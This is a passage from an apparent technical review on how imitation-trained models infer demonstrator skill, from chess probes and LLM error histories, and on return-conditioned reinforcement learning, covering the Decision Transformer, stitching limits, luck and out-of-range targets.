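Chess gives more direct evidence that a model infers skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on the text of 16 million Lichess games, without the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes in a network's internal activations, to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model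 and 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of the same size, so some of the signal is in the text itself, but training the model added a good deal.

To change the model's estimate of a player's skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference to the activations during play raises the apparent skill, and subtracting it lowers it. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. In half the conditions, the games began with 20 random moves.

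| Model and opening | Unaltered | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Win rates here count a draw as half a win. After random openings, the larger model's win rate fell by 53 percentage points to 17%, and adding the skill direction recovered half of that loss (26.5 points). For the smaller model, it recovered 46% of the loss. Lopsided positions alone would not explain the drop, because random moves should favour each side about equally and so pull the win rate towards 50%.

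Karvonen suggests, as "one potential explanation", that the model infers skill and so continues a game full of pointless moves as weak players would. The probe's results support this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the probe had trained on human games and had only two possible answers, so it may have put anything strange in the low-skill class.

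The recovery is better evidence. The skill direction added only 2.7 points after normal openings, so it seems to counteract something the random moves introduced rather than simply make the model stronger everywhere. But Karvonen suggests the model had little room to improve in normal games, whose players were already stronger on average than it was. The figures are also the best results from several strengths and placements of the intervention. The unrecovered half of the loss could come from unfamiliar positions or an imperfect correction.

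### Errors in the context of larger models

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later found a similar effect outside chess, in large language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

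When the history contained no errors, the largest models that answered directly were almost perfect at that point, so context length was not the problem. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, and greater size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even a wrong one, so the models were making new mistakes and not just carrying old ones forward. These results fit the idea that a model continues an error-filled history as a careless author would.

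Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to produce a likely continuation, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh.

Other experiments suggest that models copy earlier answers rather than infer a level of skill. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice science questions with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models chose wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time, and the effect appeared even when the researchers had picked the wrong answers at random. A model that had only inferred that it was imitating a poor student should spread its errors over the other wrong options too.

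In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong draft solutions lowered the scores of most reasoning models by about 10–20%. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions resembled the wrong draft in structure, even when the models were told that the draft was wrong. The strongest models' scores fell much less. On a set of hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 52% to 18%, but left Gemini 3 Pro at 99%. Reasoning therefore does not always protect a model. Cheng and colleagues told their models to check the draft, whereas the Qwen3 models could ignore their earlier answers.

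### Telling skill inference from unfamiliarity

A chess model might play badly after random moves because it has inferred that it is imitating a weak player, or because such positions were rare in its training data. The two explanations make different predictions.

| Test | If the model infers low skill | If the position is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the same position by good moves or by poor ones | Worse play after poor moves | Equally good play |
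| Reach a rare position by good moves | Little change | Worse play |
| Let only the opponent move at random | A smaller drop | A similar drop |
| Tell the model that the player is strong | Play recovers | Play stays poor |

The first test is probably the cleanest, because the board is identical. For example, both players in one game could take two moves to bring a bishop to a square it could have reached in one. In the third test, some drop would remain even under skill inference, because chess websites match players of similar strength, so a weak opponent suggests a weak player.

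The last test uses Maia-2, a later model of human chess that is explicitly given the players' ratings and sees the board but no move history, whereas Karvonen's models had to infer skill from the moves. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) changed only the rating in positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the network's final layer raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%.

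A model that imitates a weak player can therefore retain the information it needs to play well, which makes Karvonen's explanation more plausible. This evidence is not conclusive, because Maia-2 takes its skill level from a label and cannot infer one from earlier blunders.

If a label identified the demonstrator exactly, the weights in the formula would be fixed and no blunder could shift them. A rating is less exact because it covers many players with different habits. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, seven earlier positions as well as the ratings, partly because players' earlier choices can reveal their plans and weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie the full sequence of moves. A sharper version of Karvonen's experiment could start either model from random openings with the rating set high and measure how much of the loss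 remains.

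## Return conditioning and the conditions under which it works

In return conditioning, engineers train a policy to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed, then give it a high return as input at run time. Unlike a chess rating, which describes a player's usual strength, a return describes how one episode turned out. Any recording with rewards already contains it. Return conditioning can correct an error that most demonstrators share, which a majority vote cannot do. It works only if someone in the data achieved the requested return and the environment contains little randomness.

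### Returns as commands

Schmidhuber (2019) set out the method in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. The model takes a desired reward as input and predicts an action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the reward that an action will bring. It trains on recorded actions, each paired in hindsight with the reward that followed. If a cart turned right and earned −4, that turn is a correct response to the command "earn −4 from here", even if the driver was hoping for −2. Any two moments in a recording define such a command, so one trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

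When there are few states and actions, counting is enough. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability of an action as

P(a | s, g, m) = N(s, a, g, m) / N(s, g, m)

Here N(s, g, m) is the number of recorded segments that start in state s, last m steps and earn a total of g. The numerator counts only the segments that begin with action a. In larger problems most combinations never occur, so a neural network replaces the counts. After each step at run time, the software subtracts the reward from the desired return and one from the number of steps left.

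Srivastava and colleagues' agents collected their own data. They started with random actions, trained on the best episodes so far, tried commands at or somewhat above the average return of those episodes, and repeated the cycle. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, applies the same idea to a fixed set of recordings. It represents an episode as the sequence

g₁, s₁, a₁, g₂, s₂, a₂, …

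where g_t is the return from step t to the end. The transformer receives the last K steps (30 in most of the Atari experiments) and learns to predict only the actions. Chen and colleagues found that predicting the states or returns as well did not improve performance.

At run time the user supplies g₁, the target return. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the target for the next step is 7. The model also receives its earlier targets, but *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that these are unnecessary and make performance worse.

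### The reweighting formula

With unlimited data, the policy again learns the recorded frequency of each action, but now only among steps with the same state and the same return. By the definition of conditional probability, this frequency is

π(a | s, g) = P(a, g | s) / P(g | s)

The numerator is the probability that the demonstrators take action a, multiplied by the probability that return g then follows. Substituting this gives Bayes' rule:

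π(a | s, g) = π_dem(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The conditioned policy therefore multiplies the demonstrators' probability of each action by the ratio of the target return's probability after that action to its average probability. For the cart whose demonstrator turned left eight times in ten, a target of −2 gives left a probability of 0.8 × 1/0.8 = 1, and a target of −4 gives right a probability of 0.2 × 1/0.2 = 1. The same network takes the short or the long corridor depending on the target return.

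Return conditioning still assigns zero probability to any action that no demonstrator took. It also gives little weight to a good action that the demonstrators usually followed with mistakes, because P(g | s, a) depends on what they did after action a.

### Correcting a shared error

Suppose a cart passes four junctions on its way to the loading bay. At each junction a short corridor takes one minute and a long one takes two, so the rewards are −1 and −2. The demonstrators take the short corridor 20% of the time, independently at each junction, so their average return is −7.2. A clone that samples its actions also averages −7.2, but one that always takes the most likely action takes the long corridor every time and scores −8.

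| Target return | Share of recordings with that return | Chance of the short corridor at the first junction | Return achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 41% | 0% | −8 |
| −7 | 41% | 25% | −7 |
| −6 | 15% | 50% | −6 |
| −5 | 2.6% | 75% | −5 |
| −4 | 0.16% | 100% | −4 |

For a target of −5, three of the four corridors must be short. After a short first corridor, the demonstrators have a 0.096 chance of taking exactly two more short ones, and their overall chance of scoring −5 is 0.0256. The formula therefore gives the clone a 0.2 × 0.096/0.0256 = 0.75 chance of taking the short corridor first. If the cart takes the long corridor first, the target becomes −5 − (−2) = −3, and the clone takes the short corridor at all three remaining junctions.

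Given a target return of −4, the clone drives the best route every time, though only one recording in 625 contains it. The other recordings are labelled with lower returns, so the clone doesn't copy their mistakes at this target.

### The guarantee and its three assumptions

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound on the gap between a conditioned policy's return and its target return. Their Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any policy, and rewards between 0 and 1. It also makes three assumptions about the task and the target.

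Return coverage requires that the target occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting state. Near-determinism requires that, after any action in any state, the reward or the next state differs from a fixed rule with probability at most ε. Consistency requires that the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, which the subtraction at run time ensures. Under these assumptions,

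E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The function f gives the target return, so f(s₁) is the target in the starting state s₁. E averages over starting states. π_f is the policy conditioned on those targets, and H is the number of steps. J is the policy's expected return, whereas in Ross and Bagnell's bound J is a cost. The left-hand side is the average amount by which the agent misses its target.

When ε is zero, the proof is short. The probability that the conditioned policy produces a whole sequence of actions is the product of the reweighting formula over all the steps. Since the first action has only one possible reward and next state, the chance of the target return after that action equals the chance of the reduced target in the next state. These two quantities appear in the numerator of one step and the denominator of the next, so they cancel, and only this remains:

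P(a₁, …, a_H) = π_dem(a₁ | s₁) ⋯ π_dem(a_H | s_H) / P(g | s₁)

for sequences whose return is g, and zero for all others. The agent therefore reproduces the recordings that achieved the target, in the proportions in which they occur. This assumes that the state includes everything on which the demonstrators based their choices.

Randomness disrupts the cancellation because some recordings reach the target by luck. If only a share α of recordings reach the target, and each has probability ε of reaching it by luck, then lucky recordings can make up roughly ε/α of the behaviour the clone imitates. Conditioning on a rare target is therefore much more sensitive to luck than conditioning on a common one.

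We can apply the bound to the four junctions by counting a short corridor as 1 and a long one as 0. Suppose one time in a thousand, a short corridor is blocked and takes two minutes, or a long one is unusually clear and takes one minute.

| Target number of short corridors | α | Upper bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 10 |

The last bound is useless, since no cart can fall short by more than 4. It is also far too pessimistic here, because a clone with a target of 4 still chooses the short corridor at the first junction 99.6% of the time. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in other problems the loss is as large as the bound, up to a constant factor.

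*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) also finds that deterministic environments are a safe starting point, because the policies and their values change continuously as such an environment becomes slightly random. Theorem 1 shows that the size of the change can depend heavily on how common the target is.

The result is exactly optimal when the environment is deterministic (ε = 0), the target occurs in the data from every starting state (α > 0), and the target equals the best return that any policy can achieve from that state. The last condition is easy to overlook because the theorem measures only the distance from the target, so an agent that is asked for −7 and achieves −7 satisfies it even if a better return is possible. Starting states may vary at random, but the user must then know the best return from each.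 For example, a return of −4 is unachievable for a cart with six junctions ahead and too low a target for a cart with two.

### Why the method cannot stitch in general

Return coverage can fail completely even when the recordings contain every move the agent needs. For example, two drivers might supply equal numbers of recordings, where a delivery to the customer earns a reward of 1.

| Driver | Route | Share of that driver's recordings | Return |
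|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Depot → hub → car park | 50% | 0 |
| Morning | Depot → yard | 50% | 0 |
| Evening | Station → hub → customer | 100% | 1 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show by example that return conditioning cannot in general stitch together parts of different recordings. In an example based on theirs, a cart that starts at the depot should drive to the hub and then to the customer. The data contain both moves, but never in the same recording.

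If the user asks for a return of 1 at the depot, the formula divides zero by zero, because no recording from the depot earned 1. If the user asks for 0, the cart goes to the hub half the time. The target is still 0 when it gets there, and every recording that left the hub and earned 0 went to the car park, so the cart never makes a delivery.

Dynamic programming solves this problem because it works on single moves instead of whole recordings. It assigns each action a value Q, the best return obtainable after taking it:

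Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max_b Q(s′, b)

Here s′ is the next state and b ranges over the actions available there. At the hub, driving to the customer has value 1 and driving to the car park has value 0. Driving from the depot to the hub therefore has value 0 + 1 = 1, while driving from the depot to the yard has value 0. This works even though the two good moves came from different drivers. Q-learning and many other reinforcement-learning methods estimate these values from recorded moves.

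| Method | Deliveries from the depot |
|---|---|
| Plain clone that receives only the current place | 33% |
| Plain clone that also receives the route so far | 0% |
| Return conditioning, target 0 throughout | 0% |
| Return conditioning on the current place, target raised to 1 at the hub | 50% |
| Dynamic programming | 100% |

The plain clone without memory stitches routes together by accident. Two-thirds of the recorded departures from the hub go to the customer, so the clone sometimes switches there from the morning driver's route to the evening driver's. The switching helps here, although it kept the cart wandering in the corridor with two exits. Memory prevents the switching in both cases.

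A trained network will still output an action when conditioned on a return of 1 at the depot, and it might generalise well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. In the easy version, every recording from the starting area went up towards the region where other recordings led to the goal. A small return-conditioned network that received only the current state did almost as well as dynamic programming, but a Decision Transformer failed because of its memory. When the researchers added recordings that went right from the starting area, the small network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the demonstrators' usual first move, and the high target return had contributed little.

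Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that recording every action in every state does not solve the problem, even in a deterministic environment. For models without memory, they use two tasks with different rewards that produce identical training examples of state, return and action, so any such model must fail on at least one of them. They also tested a maze in which half of the recordings showed a detour to the goal and the other half showed only the start of the direct route. The best recording had a return of 71.8, and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2.

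More recordings of the same kind would not help either. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues point out in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) that some pairs of start and goal never occur in one trajectory, however many trajectories the same demonstrators record, so the model would have to generalise to these pairs. They also found that popular benchmark datasets, which supposedly test for stitching, do contain many of the "unseen" pairs, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can stitch.

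### Ways of adding stitching

Chen and colleagues did train a model on random walks through a graph and get shortest paths from it. Two features of the experiment explain the apparent contradiction. A random walker can follow any path, so with enough data the best path from each starting point appears in full in at least one recording. The model also generated a new target return at each node, set to the highest plausible value, instead of carrying over a target from the start.

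Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, turn the second feature into a general method. At each step, their agent sets its target to the highest return in the data from the current state. The method drops the consistency assumption, and they prove that in theory the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy with a consistent target. In the depot example, the agent raises its target to 1 at the hub, but nothing leads it to choose the hub over the yard, so it delivers half the time. An extension that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy that the data support.

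The agent has to estimate the highest recorded return, which is harder when good recordings are rare. Liu and colleagues used a high quantile of the recorded returns as the estimate in a maze where some recordings reached the goal and others stopped short. When 10% of the recordings reached the goal, the 95th percentile was high enough for the agent to stitch recordings together, but the 85th was not. When only 1% reached it, the agent succeeded with the 99th percentile and failed with the 90th. An agent that always pursues the highest recorded return can also clearly be misled by lucky outcomes when outcomes are random.

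Zhou and colleagues create the missing trajectories. They train a simulator and a plain clone on the recordings, let the clone act in the simulator, and keep the runs whose predicted return beats the best recording. They then train a return-conditioned policy on those runs. The method makes use of the clone's accidental switches between routes. It raised the average maze return to 91.5. In three simulated robot tasks, some recordings showed only the first half of the job and others only the second. The Decision Transformer never completed any of these tasks. Plain cloning succeeded in 7%, 38% and 61% of attempts on the three tasks, and the simulator method in 48%, 51% and 68%.

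Ghugare and colleagues relabel the recordings instead. They find a second trajectory with a state close to the original goal, then replace that goal with a later state from the second trajectory. In the depot example, a recorded drive from the depot to the hub could then also serve as an example of how to start a trip to the customer. This improved performance on unseen combinations by up to a factor of 2.5, but it requires a way to measure which states are close.

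*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists versions of the Decision Transformer that add stitching by generating waypoints, changing the length of the history, or replacing recorded returns with estimates from Q-learning. Using Q-learning estimates brings dynamic programming back into training. Plain return conditioning still has difficulty combining good fragments that never appeared together, a limitation described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

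Larger networks might reduce the problem. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid and tested them on diagonally opposite quarters. They also trained agents with some boxes already in place and tested them with none in place. Methods that learned values from complete returns could stitch experience together to some extent, and enlarging the network helped more than switching to dynamic programming. But these agents learned by acting in the environment and estimated values for their actions, so the experiments do not show that a larger Decision Transformer would learn to stitch from fixed recordings.

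### When good recordings are exponentially rare

Even when the best trajectory can occur in the data, collecting it may take an impractical number of recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrate this with a deterministic task that amounts to choosing between two levers. Each pull of lever A gives a reward of 1, and each pull of lever B gives 0.5. After choosing a lever, the player has 20 chances to pull it, but gets no further reward after skipping one. The best plan is to choose A and pull it 20 times.

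The demonstrators choose each lever half the time. At each chance they pull A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5. They therefore earn, on average, about 0.11 from the better lever and 0.5 from the worse one.

| Target return | Share of recordings with that return | Chance that the clone chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 42% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.44% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.025% | 1.8% |
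| 11 | About 1 in 220 billion | 100% |

Raising the target return makes the clone less likely to choose lever A, the better one, until the target exceeds 10, the most that lever B can yield. To get a return of 3, a demonstrator has to pull A three times in a row (probability 0.001) or B six times in a row (probability 0.016). The return therefore depends on the demonstrators' failure to keep pulling the same lever, as well as on how good the lever is. The model trained on random players in Douglas and colleagues' card game avoided a good first card for much the same reason.

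A target above 10 requires at least 11 consecutive pulls of A, which occur in one recording out of 200 billion. With only 10 chances to pull, the corresponding figure is one in two million. Every two extra steps multiply the number of recordings needed by ten, so that number grows in proportion to 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps.

Dynamic programming needs far less data. One recording in 20 contains a pull of lever A, which shows that the lever gives a reward of 1 and that the player can pull again. If the lever works the same way at every step, the method can add up the rewards from 20 consecutive pulls even if no recording contains two in a row.

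A second theorem from Brandfonbrener and colleagues covers a model with imperfect training. The further loss is at most

(C/α) · H² · √(2L)

L measures how far the trained policy is from the ideal conditioned policy, averaged over the data. C limits how much more often the conditioned agent visits a state than the demonstrators did, and the condition on α must now hold in every state, not just at the start. When the error comes from having too few recordings, the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of their number, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many recordings. Liu and colleagues obtain the same rate for their method and suspect that a better proof would improve the rate. Filtered behaviour cloning, which trains only on the highest-scoring recordings, has a similar problem when successes are rare.

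A task's reward function can also make successful recordings rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded 100 random walks that drifted towards one corner of a square with a goal region in the middle. When the reward increased gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned agents did well, though not as well as the best dynamic-programming method. When the reward was 1 in the goal but −1 per step in a surrounding ring, walks that crossed the goal usually spent longer in the ring and ended with a negative return. Return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return from those recordings.

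### The costs of dynamic programming

Dynamic programming can also fail, because its update takes the maximum estimated value over all actions, including those that nobody tried in that state. The values of untried actions are guesses, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. Later updates build on this error. Methods for fixed datasets reduce it by penalising or avoiding untried actions.

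The network must also be able to represent the values after every update, not only the final values. This condition is called Bellman completeness. Zhou and colleagues construct tasks in which a return-conditioned network of fixed size can represent the best policy, while a Q-learning network has to grow in proportion to the number of states. In their maze, four offline reinforcement-learning methods that should have been able to stitch had average scores between 26.4 and 77.9, and the results varied widely between training runs.

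Whether return conditioning or dynamic programming works better depends on the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming did far better in mazes that required stitching. On a simulated pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, the return-conditioned Decision Transformer did better. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the dynamic-programming methods matched it.

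If the demonstrators are already good, conditioning on the return may add almost nothing. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulates a shop that has to sell 30 perishable items over 20 periods with random demand. The training data came from a sensible pricing rule with some random variation. Plain cloning earned 96.8% of the best possible return, a small return-conditioned network 97.0% and a Decision Transformer 96.3%. Three Q-learning methods that guard against untried actions earned 92–93%, and one without that protection earned 25%.

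Rawat then made 90% of the recorded prices random. Plain cloning still earned at least 95%, because choosing the most common price filtered out the random ones. Both return-conditioned models fell to 86%.

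## Why a high target return can produce unexpected behaviour

A high target return can backfire for four reasons. First, high returns in the data may reflect luck. In Rawat's simulated shop, some of the best-selling episodes probably resulted more from eager customers than from good prices. Second, the target may be one that no demonstrator achieved. Third, the model may have learned to ignore the target. Fourth, the return may leave out something the user cares about. These problems need different remedies, and solving one can make another worse.

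### Returns that came from luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions, which the demonstrators choose equally often. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The small gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, an average of −2.5. The big gamble averages −5, and its reward is never exactly 1.

If the user asks for a return of 1, the agent copies the recordings that earned 1. Two-thirds of these show the safe action and one-third show a small gamble that paid off. The agent therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

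(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17

More recordings would not help, because they would contain the same proportions. Gambles that lost have a different return, so at this target the agent learns only from gambles that won.

Setting the target return to the big gamble's prize is worse. No other action can return that amount, so the agent always takes the big gamble and loses 5 on average. A plain clone, which chooses all three actions equally often, loses only 2.17 on average. A low temperature would help at a target of 1, where the agent is twice as likely to choose the safe action as the gamble, but not at the higher target, where it has only one action to imitate.

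Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case where no target return produces the best policy. Demonstrators choose between two actions. They choose the first 10% of the time, and it earns a reward of 1 in 90% of attempts. They choose the second 90% of the time, and it earns that reward in only 10% of attempts. Out of 1,000 recordings, each action has 90 successes, so an agent with a target of 1 chooses each action half the time.

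| Policy | Chance of choosing the better action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone, sampling | 10% | 0.18 |
| Return conditioning, target 0 | 1.2% | 0.11 |
| Return conditioning, target 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.90 |

A target return of 1 nearly triples the reward, but the agent still earns little more than half of what it could. The data contain only returns of 0 and 1, so the user has no better target to choose.

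In general, as Rawat puts it, a high target return favours actions whose best outcomes are very good over actions that are good on average. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that has a 1% chance of a reward of 100 with one that always gives 10. An agent with a target of 100 chooses the first and gets 1 on average, while an agent with a target of 10 gets 10. Lowering the target is sometimes enough to stop the agent choosing the worse action, but the user has to know that the 100 came from luck.

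These failures seem to conflict with a reassuring result. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that an agent that exactly imitates the successful recordings never succeeds less often than its demonstrators. For a task with one step, the relative gain is

(new success rate − old success rate) / old success rate = Var(Q) / V²

Conditioning exactly on success increases the success rate by a fraction Var(Q)/V², where Q is the success rate of an action, V is the demonstrators' overall success rate, and the variance is over the actions they choose. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, this fraction is 0.0576/0.0324 = 1.78, which matches the rise from 0.18 to 0.50. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. When exact conditioning fails to improve the success rate, it therefore hardly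 changes the policy.

However, Russo's guarantee covers how often the agent succeeds, not how much it earns on average. In the gambling game, asking for the big prize makes the agent win it three times as often as the demonstrators did, but also more than doubles the average loss.

### Separating luck from choice

Paster and colleagues prove which goals an agent can reliably reach by imitating the recordings that reached them. Let z be the goal, such as a particular return. With unlimited data, the agent reaches it reliably only if

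P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_(t−1)) = P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_(t−1), z)

In other words, once we know what happened so far and what the agent did, also knowing that the recording reached z must not help us predict what the environment did next. A return of 1 in the gambling game doesn't meet this condition, because if we know a recording reached it, we know that any gamble in that recording won.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average that passes the test. One network sorts the recordings into clusters. A second network learns to predict the next state from the past, the action and the cluster, while the first learns to make that prediction harder, which removes information about luck from the clusters. The first network must also keep enough information to predict the demonstrators' actions, because otherwise it could put every recording in one cluster. ESPER then labels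 each recording with the average return of its cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these labels.

In the gambling game, each of the three actions would ideally have its own cluster, with labels of 1, −2.5 and −5. With these labels, a target of 1 always leads to the safe action. In practice, ESPER earned 1.0, while a Decision Transformer earned −0.02 at its best target.

Paster and colleagues also tested a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle where the player merges numbered tiles and new ones appear at random. The agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The data mixed games by an expert program with games by a random player. At their best target returns, the Decision Transformer averaged 0.57 and ESPER averaged 0.81. Conservative Q-learning, a dynamic-programming method that guards against untried actions, averaged 0.70. The Decision Transformer did no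 better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

ESPER needs a good model of how the environment changes, which can be hard to learn. It also trains two networks against each other, a process that is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and can produce different clusters in different runs. Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER does not account for random rewards and can give the same label to two very different behaviours with the same average return. A policy trained on those labels may mix the behaviours, much as a clone mixes two routes around an obstacle.

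Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, gives the policy a learned code z for what happens later in the recording, instead of a return. The code may carry information about the demonstrator's future actions but not about chance events:

I(r_t; z | h_t, a_t) = 0 and I(s_(t+1); z | h_t, a_t) = 0

Here h_t is the history up to and including the current state, and I is the information that z adds about the next reward or the next state. At run time, the software draws many codes, estimates the average return for each and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and representative data, the agent's average return equals that estimate.

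Dichotomy of Control tested its method on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action problem with 1,000 recordings. The method came close to the best possible reward, while return conditioning and filtered behaviour cloning did not favour either action. The paper also used FrozenLake, a game in which the player often slips sideways on ice. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 70%, it did little better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. The method requires three extra learned components (the code, a way to draw new codes and the estimate of their returns), and it does not stitch recordings together.

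On the road, luck often comes from other drivers. A turn in front of another car may end well only because the other driver was cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) addresses this without modelling the other drivers in detail. Its method trains two networks to predict the return, one with the newest state and one without it. If the predictions differ greatly, something outside the agent's control has probably just changed the outcome. In predictable stretches, the agent conditions on the return up to the next uncertain moment, while in uncertain stretches it ignores returns and imitates the recorded driver.

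This raised the driving score in a simulator by 5.2 percentage points in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points in new ones, compared with strong alternatives. However, the agent goes back to plain cloning where driving is hardest to predict, so it can inherit any bad habits drivers have at busy junctions.

### Targets that the data do not contain

Bad luck can also push the target out of range during an episode. Suppose the agent plays two rounds of the gambling game with a target of 2, and it takes the small gamble first and loses 6. The target for the second round is then 2 − (−6) = 8, which neither the safe action nor the small gamble can reach.

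More often, the user sets a target from the start that is higher than any return in the data. The loss covers only returns that occur in the data, so training does not determine what the model does at other targets. Suppose a walking robot leans forward 4 degrees in recordings that earned 40 and 5 degrees in recordings that earned 50. One network might learn to lean one degree for every 10 points, and another might learn the same rule with a maximum of 5 degrees. Both fit the recordings perfectly. At a target of 100, the first robot leans 10 degrees and may fall over, while the second walks as it did at 50.

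Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found both patterns in real networks, using recordings of simulated running and hopping robots from the public D4RL collection. A small network given only the current state and the target return followed the target up to roughly the best return in the data. With higher targets, its performance collapsed on a dataset of mostly poor recordings but held up on two better datasets. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed flat.

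Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer's line was flat because the model was not using the high targets, which is possible because the target and the state enter as separate tokens. When they joined each target to its state in a single token, the transformer followed the target more closely but, like the small network, got worse quickly when the target was outside the range of the data. The flat line therefore does not show that the original transformer had learned what to do at high targets.

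To make the small network more reliable, Nguyen and colleagues trained it more often on high-return recordings. They also took the best 5% of recordings, raised their return labels above the highest return in the data, and trained the network to predict the same actions as before. This gave the network examples of the best demonstrators' actions to follow at excessive targets. On recordings of a running robot called halfcheetah, made by a mediocre policy, the method raised the score from 16.2 to 42.2 when the target was the expert's return. Across nine datasets, the small network's average score rose from 64.6 to 76.5, while the Decision Transformer's rose only from 66.7 to 71.9. The method prevents a collapse, but it mostly keeps the agent close to the best recordings and does not make it play like an expert.

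Capping the target is less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues found that the small network did best with a target of 80% of the highest recorded return on one dataset and 100% on two others. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with the same kind of network. They compared their own method, which chooses a target from the data at each step, with fixed targets set at 70%, 90% or 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's.

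| Dataset | Target at 70% | Target at 90% | Target at 110% | Target chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, mediocre policy | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 | 53.0 |
| Walker2d, mediocre and expert policies | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |
| Total for nine datasets | 490.6 | 523.7 | 502.7 | 601.9 |

Raising the target helped when half of the recordings came from an expert, but hurt when all of them came from a mediocre policy. Choosing targets from the data gave nearly the best result in both situations without any trial runs. With a Decision Transformer, the same method raised the total only from 672.6 to about 688, perhaps because the transformer was already less sensitive to targets that were too high.

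This method needs an extra network and careful tuning, and it can make the problem of luck worse. Given a choice between a 1% chance of a return of 100 and a certain return of 10, it chooses the gamble, because 100 is the highest return in the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments the policy they aim for can be arbitrarily far from the best one. For Atari games, Lee and colleagues had the model itself predict which returns were plausible, then favoured the high ones.

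*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Doctor, that checks the action instead of the target. Doctor generates several candidate actions from targets close to the requested one. A second part of the network estimates the return of each candidate, and the agent takes the one whose estimate is closest to the request. When the researchers removed many of the high-return recordings, Doctor still came closer to its targets than other return-conditioned models.

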